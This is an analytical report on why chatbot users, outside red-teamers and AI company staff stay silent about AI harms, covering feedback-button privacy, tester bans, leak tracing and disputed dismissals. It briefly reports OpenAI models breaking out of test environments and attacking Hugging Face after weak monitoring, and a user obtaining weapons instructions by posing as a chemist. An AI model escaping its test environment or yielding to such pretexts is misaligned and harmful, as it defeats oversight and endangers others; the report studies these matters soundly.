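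Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. It referred to "hundreds of millions of users" in a letter to Canadian ministers, so the rate was very roughly one referral per million users over the three months.

Few users will make that calculation, and they are more likely to hear about a single case. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on a USA Today story, describes one. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his chats. A deputy who read them said they did not include ChatGPT's replies. The man pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received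 eight years' probation.

If such a man stopped confiding in ChatGPT, Schauer would call it benign deterrence. It would be a chilling effect if a novelist dropped a murder plot, or if a frightened woman decided not to ask about her ex-partner's threats. OpenAI is also under pressure to refer more people to the police. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge because the company had not alerted police to an account it had banned. OpenAI promised the ministers a stronger referral protocol.

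Advertisers and analytics firms may receive data too. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the web traffic. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the web address or identifier of the chat. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay visits. Several chatbots also sent the test account's name or email address.

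Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, and in that mode no conversation content or user identity reached an outside company. The experiment used test accounts and one prompt per session, so it measured exposure, not whether people change their behaviour because of this tracking. Many users probably don't know about the tracking.

### Why a complaint exposes the person who makes it

Suppose a man spends an hour telling a chatbot about his drinking, his insomnia and a row with his boss. The chatbot then recommends a dangerous dose of sleeping pills, and he presses the thumbs-down button.

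1. The company needs his side of the conversation to judge the answer. A dose that is safe for a sober person may be dangerous for someone who has been drinking.
2. The button can send much more than the relevant question. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company stores the entire related conversation. In OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company reserves the right to train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. If a Gemini user has switched off Keep Activity, feedback gives Google the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps.
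3. The company may then keep the material for longer. Anthropic removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but keeps feedback for up to five years. Google normally keeps a chat for 72 hours when Keep Activity is off, but reviewed feedback and the associated chats can stay for up to three years.
4. Someone may read it. Google has specially trained teams to review feedback.
5. The man's own words may identify him. Anthropic separates feedback from the user ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. Neither measure by itself removes his boss's name from the text.

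A user who doesn't want to share personal details could open a new chat and try to get the same answer without them. That may not work, because some faults depend on what was said earlier in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that some safety risks only become clear over a long conversation. The most useful evidence of such a fault may therefore also be the most embarrassing to send.

Users who broke the rules have more to fear from reporting a harmful response. Someone who got weapons instructions by pretending to be a chemist has to reveal the pretence when reporting them. However, the company's software may already have flagged the exchange, in which case a complaint adds little risk. It mainly makes a person more likely to read the exchange, and users may overestimate the consequences of that.

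Even a small fear of punishment could matter, because the user gains so little from a complaint. In the rule for deciding whether to report, suppose that V = 100 but one thumbs-down has only a 1% chance of changing anything, so the left side is 1. Pressing a button is easy, so let k = 0.2. With L = 100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment, the right side is 0.3 and he reports. If he reads about the Florida case and starts to think the chance is one in a hundred, the right side rises to 1.2 and he doesn't report. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a risk that would hardly affect a determined whistleblower might stop a casual complaint.

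Some users are unsure what the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons do. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user o.auth worried that the presence of the buttons meant OpenAI was training on the chats. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible after someone opts out. The worry was partly justified, since pressing one can make the conversation available for training.

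The business-customer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the owner of a team or enterprise plan can switch off members' ability to send feedback. Anthropic would then receive no thumbs-down reports from that organisation, however many members wanted to complain.

### What people leave out

The best evidence of self-censorship by chatbot users comes from a study of reproductive health. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used a general-purpose chatbot for sexual or reproductive health information. Some identified as non-binary. Nine lived in states that ban abortion and nine in states where it is legal.

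Fifteen of the 18 said they had deliberately kept information from the chatbot, such as their names, symptoms or demographic details. One woman in Tennessee wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't, "because I didn't want to share that". Another kept her questions vague, knowing that she got only general answers as a result. But 11 had disclosed personal information, so at least eight did both.

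Abortion was the topic that worried participants most. Of the nine participants in states that restrict abortion, six gave legal risk as their main reason for not asking chatbots about it, and only two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five had asked or would ask, and four would not. The groups are too small for this difference to mean much on its own, but the participants' reasons are more informative. One said people in states with bans should assume that their data "are going straight to the authorities".

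OpenAI's published rules do not describe automatic reporting of that kind. But all 18 participants were uncertain about some of what the companies did with their data, and 15 thought the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. This looks more like Schauer's account than Penney's, because the participants feared a specific legal penalty and didn't know how likely it was.

The interviews have two main limits. Kaleva and colleagues recruited only people who had already used chatbots for this purpose, which excluded anyone too frightened to start. They also relied on what participants remembered doing or expected to do, and some of the answers about abortion were hypothetical. The researchers had no chat logs to check these answers against and no record of how the same people behaved before they became worried.

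People in romantic relationships with chatbots expressed similar worries but became less guarded over time. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied 17 adults from Asia, Europe and North America in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*. Eleven worried that others might see their conversations, and seven worried about surveillance by the platform. One participant feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction".

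All 17 nevertheless said they opened up more as they grew attached. One man said of his AI partner, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day." A woman who hesitated to send a photograph told the chatbot she was worried about privacy. She sent it after the chatbot replied that it wouldn't store the picture, although such a reply is poor evidence of what the company running the chatbot will keep.

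Nine participants still took care to protect their own or other people's identities. Some played a character, left faces out of photographs or kept their bank details to themselves. They cared about privacy but had decided that some information was worth giving up. Ma and colleagues recruited people who were or had been in these relationships, many through online communities, so this sample would also miss people whom surveillance had put off entirely.

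People in this group more often feared exposure to friends, family or colleagues than surveillance by the platform. Similarly, *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share chatbot accounts, reports that the possibility of a co-user looking affected which topics people raised, how they worded their messages and how much detail they gave. Some opened separate free accounts for private questions. One participant's colleagues had joked about a fortune-telling request they found in the shared history.

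This is the closest evidence of people changing how they use a chatbot because someone might be watching, although it is self-reported. The watcher was someone they knew, who might tease them about what they wrote. A stranger reviewing flagged chats for a company may have a much weaker effect, which would fit Penney's view that individualised threats are more powerful. A user whose employer administers the account is closer to the shared-account case, because OpenAI lets administrators of business accounts see members' content.

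Two other studies describe people becoming more careful when they thought about data collection. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that a panel for managing private information had made them more cautious. One had started removing or faking personal details. The participants said this to researchers who had just asked them to think about privacy, so the change may not have lasted.

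*I, Robot?* (2025) is one author's account of using a device that speaks typed words aloud. The author logged these conversations for research for seven months, became more careful about phrasing, and called this "an automatic, subconscious response" to knowing that the words were being stored. This is a single case, and the author knew that the logs were for analysis, but it lends some support to Penney's claim that people can conform without noticing.

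### Before and after the headlines

All of this evidence is self-reported. A better test would compare chatbot use before and after a publicised event, as Penney did with Wikipedia. Several events would suit such a test. In 2025 a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to retain consumer ChatGPT content and API data. OpenAI told users that the data was under a separate legal hold, that the newspaper would not get it automatically, and that the company was challenging the order. Altman's apology and the Florida case followed in 2026.

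No published study appears to have used any of these events to measure whether users changed what they asked or reported. Penney could use public page counts, but outsiders have no equivalent record of prompts or complaints. OpenAI could compare sensitive questions and thumbs-down reports before and after the 2025 order, using accounts that the order didn't cover as a comparison group.

A fall in the total number of complaints would not by itself show that users had become less willing to report harm. Suppose users sent 1,000 complaints about dangerous medical answers in the month before some event and 700 in the month after. If the chatbot gave 100,000 such answers in the first month and a safer model gave only 70,000 in the second, users complained about 1% of them in both months. Without an estimate of the number of harmful answers, an improvement in safety would look like a chilling effect.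 A redesigned feedback button could also reduce complaints and produce the same false result.

The available figures mostly concern reports about users. Besides the government requests, OpenAI lists 126,597 reports it sent to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. These figures don't measure how often users complained that ChatGPT had given them a harmful answer, or how often they saw one and said nothing. Complaints to public bodies would also leave the total number of harmful answers users saw unknown, and state reporting portals alone would not solve that problem.

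### People confide anyway

The strongest evidence against a large chilling effect is how much people tell chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47.0% of survey respondents used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35.3% for personal finances, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance, even though respondents had expressed clear reservations about chatbot privacy. If only one in twenty of OpenAI's users discussed their mental health, that would still be at least ten million people.

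Privacy can make a chatbot less attractive. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people how helpful they expected chatbots with various privacy controls to be for emotional support. Compared with a chatbot that let them delete conversations, the odds of a higher rating were about 71% lower for one that required no login and 46% lower for one that let them opt out of model training. A record of past conversations might frighten users, but it can also make the chatbot useful to them. One participant compared using a chatbot without memory to seeing a new therapist every time.

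These findings suggest that logging doesn't frighten most users into silence, but they show only that the benefit of confiding often exceeds the perceived risk. A user who asks about a lump gets an answer within seconds, while one who reports a bad answer may get nothing, and any improvement mostly helps other people.

A survey of topics also misses the details people leave out. The participants who described their symptoms vaguely to Copilot or ChatGPT would still count as having used it for health advice. Researchers could look for such vagueness in the prompts, but only if users or companies shared the conversations, and users who agree to share them are probably less worried about logging than the rest.

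### Outside testers

Outside testers deliberately do what the filters are meant to catch, so they can look exactly like attackers, a problem ordinary users rarely face. OpenAI's usage policies restrict attempts to circumvent its safeguards. When its staff decide that an offence warrants a ban, they may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones.

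Testers also send far more suspicious prompts. Suppose that each one has a 0.2% chance of leading to a ban. A user who sends five has about a 1% chance of losing the account, whereas a tester who sends 500 has a 63% chance:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The figures are invented and assume that each prompt carries an independent risk. Still, a rule that hardly affects the public could make sustained testing impractical. The tester may also be banned before finding anything to report. Aviation's waiver would not help then, because a pilot earns it by filing a report.

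In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued for protecting testers, including those who do red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). They said AI companies' terms of service and enforcement made some researchers fear suspension or legal action for good-faith safety work. They considered the companies' own access programmes a poor substitute for such protection, partly because the companies could choose whom to admit.

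They proposed a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. Its legal part would stop a company from suing over good-faith research. Its technical part would protect researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue is of limited use to someone who can no longer log in. For example, an independent body could approve researchers in advance or review suspensions.

Several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, already offered some legal protection to people who looked for security bugs, but Meta and Anthropic kept the final say over who had acted in good faith. Protection for security research also doesn't necessarily cover a tester who persuades a model to give dangerous advice, since the tester hasn't broken into a system. In its 2026 description of its enforcement, OpenAI offers banned users an appeal but mentions no exemption for research.

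The companies are reasonably concerned that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. Requiring approval in advance would make that harder, but testers would have to identify themselves before they start, and the company would then know whose activity to watch. An independent body could hold the names instead, much as NASA briefly holds a pilot's name without passing it to the FAA.

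*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of AI faults and protect researchers legally, and a system for sending each report to every affected organisation. A form could let a tester describe the fault and how to reproduce it without handing over a whole day of chats. Sharing the report more widely might also increase the chance that somebody acts on it. By contrast, according to OpenAI, the thumbs-down button in the API Playground, where developers try out its models, gives developers the option of sharing the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

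The 2024 proposals drew on the researchers' own experience of testing AI systems. Their experience is credible evidence that the fear exists but, like the 30 whistleblower cases, it comes only from people who spoke up. A company that introduced a safe harbour on a known date could compare the number and seriousness of flaw reports before and after, while tracking how many people were testing. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

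## What keeps AI company staff silent, and what makes them speak?

An engineer at an AI company can assume that her employer is able to read almost everything she writes at work, while chatbot users have to guess whether anybody reads their conversations. She also has more to lose than a user does if she reports a problem. There is some direct evidence about staff at AI companies, so not everything has to be inferred from evidence about pilots or Wikipedia readers. But this evidence is mostly news stories, open letters, disputed dismissals and a few quotations, and none of it measures how many people saw a problem and kept quiet.

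### What staff can reasonably believe about monitoring

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI was using ChatGPT to look for employees who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the chatbot the text of a news article. The chatbot, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, then finds the files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

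Such a search can be powerful because each published detail shortens the list of suspects. Suppose a story contains three facts. Five hundred employees could have read the first in a shared document, 40 could have seen the second in a Slack channel, and 12 received the third by email. Perhaps only three people had access to all three facts. But the search only identifies who could have leaked them, so two or even all three of those people may be innocent.

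If an engineer complains to her manager and a colleague later takes the same complaint to a newspaper, the engineer is an obvious suspect because her name is on the internal complaint. Leak tracing could therefore discourage internal reports as well as calls to journalists, although nobody seems to have tested this.

One unnamed source is weak evidence of how well the tool works or how often OpenAI uses it, but it is enough to make a cautious employee assume the company could trace her. Outsiders may also be able to read her messages. Independent researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times story.

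### The case for watching staff

OpenAI has good reasons to monitor its employees. Around 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden the device in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

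A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), adds that a member of the Saudi royal family often communicated with him and had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing, he also used one of OpenAI's internal AI tools to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Investigators presumably learned this from a record of his searches. These are allegations, but they describe the kind of threat an AI company has to plan for.

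A spy on the payroll already has a badge, a password and a plausible reason to open files, so the locks that keep strangers out won't stop him. To catch him, the company has to notice unusual behaviour, which requires some record of ordinary behaviour. AI has also made stolen access more useful to thieves. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, whose size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search that much material for them. OpenAI told Reuters that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict access controls.

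The harm from a stolen model may be impossible to undo, because the company can't recall the model and whoever has it could remove the safeguards. People who worry most about dangerous AI therefore have a strong reason to want AI staff watched, and some OpenAI employees spent years asking for tighter security. The company also can't wait to learn an employee's motives, and its logs may look identical whether someone is copying files for a foreign government or for a regulator.

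This argument is convincing for cameras and access logs, but less so for a search that begins with a news article, because a government that steals research has no reason to publish it. Such a search will mostly find people who talked to journalists. Some of them may have leaked trade secrets or details of a security hole, which the company has a fair interest in preventing. But the same search would also find an engineer who told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

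### Contracts that needed no surveillance

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, or else lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. This was a way to discourage criticism without surveillance. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the terms would have covered even criticism based on publicly known facts. After the press exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

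Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign the contract, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Public criticism carries the critic's name, so the company doesn't need to trace it. In the rule for deciding whether to report, such a contract makes L, the loss from punishment, large and exactly known. It also silences former employees, who would otherwise be among the freest to speak because they have no job to lose.

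In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

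AIWI names seven of the signers, six of whom had already left their employers. The seventh, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was still at Google in July 2026, when he signed another open letter, so signing the earlier one did not end his career there. One researcher's experience can't show that others would have been as safe.

OpenAI set up a hotline for anonymous concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. An employee might reasonably doubt that the lawyers would protect her or act on her complaint.

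### Dismissals that colleagues have to interpret

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her objections played no part and that it fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at OpenAI.

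That uncertainty means that a false accusation of retaliation could frighten the executive's colleagues almost as much as a true one, though it doesn't show that she was right. An engineer who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the company punished the executive for speaking has reason to raise her estimate of r, the chance of being identified and punished. OpenAI may be unable to reassure the engineer without publishing evidence from a confidential personnel file.

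A larger dispute followed on 1 October, when OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the allegations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. All three had been posting regularly about AI safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

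*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), gives the fullest account of the researchers' side. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". All three denied that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs.

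If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals enforced a confidentiality rule and shouldn't worry staff who follow it, but if the researchers are right, people lost their jobs for doing work the company had assigned them. Colleagues can't easily tell which account to believe, so anyone who deals with evaluators now has to wonder how much they may share. Schauer's theory predicts silence in this situation, where the conduct may be permitted but the boundary is unclear.

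Koch founded AIWI and co-wrote the article on the January dismissal, so the two accounts are not independent. Both support his campaign for stronger protections, and OpenAI has just as strong an interest in having its denials believed.

Some insiders expect penalties milder than dismissal. In AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, one employee says they know little about their employer's whistleblowing procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking might suggest that the employee has something to report. Another employee expects that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

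Such consequences might include a duller project, a slower promotion or fewer invitations to meetings. They can deter people as effectively as dismissal if they are likely enough. Under the rule, a 50% chance of losing 30 counts as much as a 10% chance of losing 150. These smaller penalties are also much harder to prove, so a dispute over them would rarely reach a newspaper. AIWI's two quotations show that some staff think this way, but not how many.

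When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

### Surveys of staff

AIWI is trying to measure these fears with a survey developed with Coventry University. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. It has promised a report but appears not to have published results yet.

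The fear of exposure that the survey studies could also keep people from answering it. AIWI tells people to use a personal device and a private network, and lets them skip any question, including the name of their employer. To keep out impostors, it also includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer and checks how respondents move through the form. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in one place on the page but says in another that it monitors metadata on survey completion. Nervous employees might notice the contradiction and leave without responding, and the results would then exclude them.

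*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Fifty-four per cent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. Money evidently remained a reason for silence across the industry after OpenAI's retreat in 2024, since employees who lose their jobs can still lose shares that have not yet vested.

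The 82% doesn't mean that staff withhold 82% of their safety concerns. Suppose that everyone has had ten concerns and independently keeps quiet about each with a probability of 16%. Then

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

so about 83% of them will have stayed silent at least once, and 49% more than once. Those figures are close to the survey's, even though these imaginary workers voice 84% of their concerns. The question also puts an exaggerated accuracy claim in the same category as a dangerous test result. The agency published the survey on its own blog, and it is best read as a sign that self-censorship is common in meetings, not as an estimate of how many safety problems go unreported.

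### Complaints that changed nothing

Many staff have spoken up, some of them before the harm occurred. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives, in emails seen by The New York Times, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, although the headline of the Times story in Business Standard says OpenAI ignored the warnings. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

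Fear did not stop these employees from reporting internally under their own names, but their experience gave colleagues a reason to expect that reporting would be futile. It also seems to have led the employees to take their concerns outside the company, since the story includes information from them and they were not authorised to speak publicly.

The decision rule shows how a refusal can send someone to the press even if she is no less afraid than before. With made-up figures, let V = 100, L = 100 and k = 5:

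| Option | a | r | a·V | r·L + k | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email an executive | 0.3 | 0.05 | 30 | 10 | Reports |
| Email again after a refusal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Silent |
| Call a newspaper | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 25 | Reports |
| Call a newspaper despite leak tracing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 35 | Silent |

In the last row, leak tracing prevents the call to the newspaper but doesn't make the executive any more likely to listen. The company would see fewer leaks and might conclude that staff were satisfied.

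The security complaints at OpenAI went on for much longer. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including to senior leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

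The complaints may not have been entirely futile, because OpenAI did eventually act. It restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The old complaints may have contributed to these changes, or the Hugging Face attack in July may have prompted them instead. Staff who had seen only years of inaction had little reason to expect them.

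### Going to journalists

AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies disclosed concerns through journalists without being publicly named. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. The list also includes the report about OpenAI's leak-tracing tool, which was itself based on a leak.

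AIWI calls these disclosures anonymous, but most were probably confidential, because journalists usually know who their sources are. A pilot's report to NASA is confidential in the same sense until NASA returns the name. Confidentiality lowers the risk to sources, although leak tracing could still expose them.

These cases look like rerouting, and AIWI writes that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in every one. But AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side, and its summary does not establish that each source complained internally first. Some may have gone straight to a reporter because they did not expect a manager to act. That would still fit the decision rule, but the company would have had no earlier chance to respond.

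AIWI also describes six people who spoke under their own names, all of whom tried internal channels first. One still works for the company involved, and three went on to found organisations. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two court cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed. Because surveillance can follow a report, even employees who are not being watched now may fear that speaking up will attract attention.

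Some employees leave before they speak out. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, according to Fortune (2026). Resigning removes the threat of dismissal, but also the access that allowed the researcher to see problems.

### When the boss signs too

The largest public statement by AI staff came on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 of them signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A copy of that day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so about 24% withheld their names. The total had reached 1,171 when the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was updated, and Fortune later put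 it above 1,300.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the named signers, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. His reason fits Penney's account of conformity, in which people look to others before they act. Employees who privately agree may all stay quiet until a list of names shows them that others share their view.

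Signing carried unusually little risk, though. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI's chief executive said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff were also commenting on the pace of the whole industry. Publicly supporting a chief executive's position is much less risky for an engineer than accusing a manager of hiding a failed test.

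For comparison, Google and OpenAI employees signed an earlier letter in February 2026 urging their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organisers verified signatures but let people withhold their names. When Engadget reported on the letter, it had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and roughly half were anonymous.

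The share of signers who hid their names was about twice as high on the February letter, which pressed their employer, as on the July letter, which agreed with it. This difference may reflect where the signers worked rather than whether their employer approved. Google employees made up nearly nine-tenths of the February signers but only a sixth of the July signers. If 54% of Google signers and 17% of everyone else had wanted anonymity both times, 50% of the February signers and 23% of the July signers would have been anonymous. Those percentages are close to the real ones, even though the calculation assumes the employer's approval had no effect. Comparing anonymous signatures within each company would be a better test, though the subjects of the letters would still differ.

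People may also withhold their names because they fear the government, online abuse or visa trouble. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the July letter. The employees who did not sign were not necessarily afraid. Some may have disagreed with the letter, thought it pointless or never seen it.

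### Sorting the cases

Most of these cases fit more than one part of the decision rule. The table gives the best fit for each and the main reason to doubt it.

| Case | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms, exposed in 2024 | Contract: a large, known L | Nobody knows who would have spoken without them |
| Safety executive, January 2026 | Fear: colleagues may raise r | OpenAI denies retaliation |
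| Three researchers, October 2026 | Fear, made worse by unclear rules | The two sides dispute what happened |
| Insiders quoted by AIWI | Fear of small but likely penalties | AIWI chose the quotations |
| Emails about model tests | Futility, then rerouting | OpenAI's reasons are known only in outline |
| Years of security complaints | Futility, then rerouting | OpenAI later tightened security |
| Sixteen disclosures to journalists | Rerouting, with hidden names to lower r | Some sources may never have tried an internal channel |
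| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Little fear, because employers agreed | Signers were not reporting a specific harm |

Futility and rerouting are the most visible problems among the people who spoke, while fear appears mostly in what insiders expect and in how colleagues might interpret a firing. Fear may still be as large a problem, because someone too frightened to complain usually leaves no record, whereas someone who complains and gets nowhere leaves an email that a newspaper can quote.

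### Why nobody can count the silent

Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers had all spoken, and every case in the table also involves someone who spoke. Lists of known cases leave out people who stayed silent. They also leave out people whose reports worked, because when an engineer reports a fault and her manager fixes it, there is no dispute, no leak and usually no news story. It isn't surprising that all six of AIWI's named whistleblowers had to go outside their companies, since an employee who succeeded internally would have been unlikely to make the list.

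Journalists also select, printing only what they can confirm and think worth reading, and AIWI then chose 22 cases from the more than 70 it reviewed. Its 16 disclosures could come from a year in which staff noticed 20 serious problems or 2,000. Even if staff noticed 2,000, managers might have dealt with nearly all of the undisclosed ones or with hardly any.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. AIWI writes that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing public disclosure", but its named cases unfolded over years, and some of last year's anonymous sources may still go public. More disclosures could also mean that staff had become braver, had lost faith in their managers, or had more problems to report.

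The logs that make employees nervous could help fill this gap. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have counted how many employees had opened documents about the monitoring of those tests. Two warnings would suggest a very different company if three people knew than if 300 did. Investigators would still have to ask the others whether they had recognised the danger, and an employee who had kept quiet out of fear might also be afraid to admit it.

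## How does fear change what a report says, and what does silence tell the recipient?

An employee who reports a problem still has to decide how much to include. If she writes that a safety test was skipped but leaves out that her manager told her to skip it, the company may never notice that the main fact is missing. Most of the evidence on this kind of distortion comes from health care, and the best experiment on making people less afraid to answer took place in garment factories. Nobody appears to have repeated either kind of study at an AI company, so applying the results to AI staff is an inference.

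### Leaving people out, or blaming them

In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) analysed 400 consecutive incident reports from the maternity service of a British teaching hospital, then interviewed 14 of its clinicians. The most common subjects were discrepancies in records (29% of reports), communication (26%) and transfers of patients (26%). Staff wrote little about bullying, conflict or a colleague's conduct, although the interviewees thought these mattered. The reports were not anonymous, which discouraged staff from writing openly about colleagues, and junior staff in particular feared the consequences of complaining.

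Someone who read only the reports might think the unit's main troubles were paperwork and transport. Fear isn't the only explanation, because the form had compulsory fields about documentation, transfers and monitoring, so staff would have written about these even if nobody had been afraid. An AI company could get the same result if its form asked for the model's version number but had no space for who approved its release.

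Vague wording is just as hard to interpret. A nurse who writes "the dose was late" might be protecting a colleague or herself, or she might be following instructions. *Ethical Issues of Risk Management Disclosure in Healthcare Networks* points out that courts may use what hospital staff write after something goes wrong, which encourages defensive communication. WSNA's *Incident (occurrence) reporting*, guidance from an association of nurses in Washington State, tells nurses to avoid "assignment of blame, hearsay or assumptions". Researchers could separate fear from training by comparing a named and an anonymous account of the same event.

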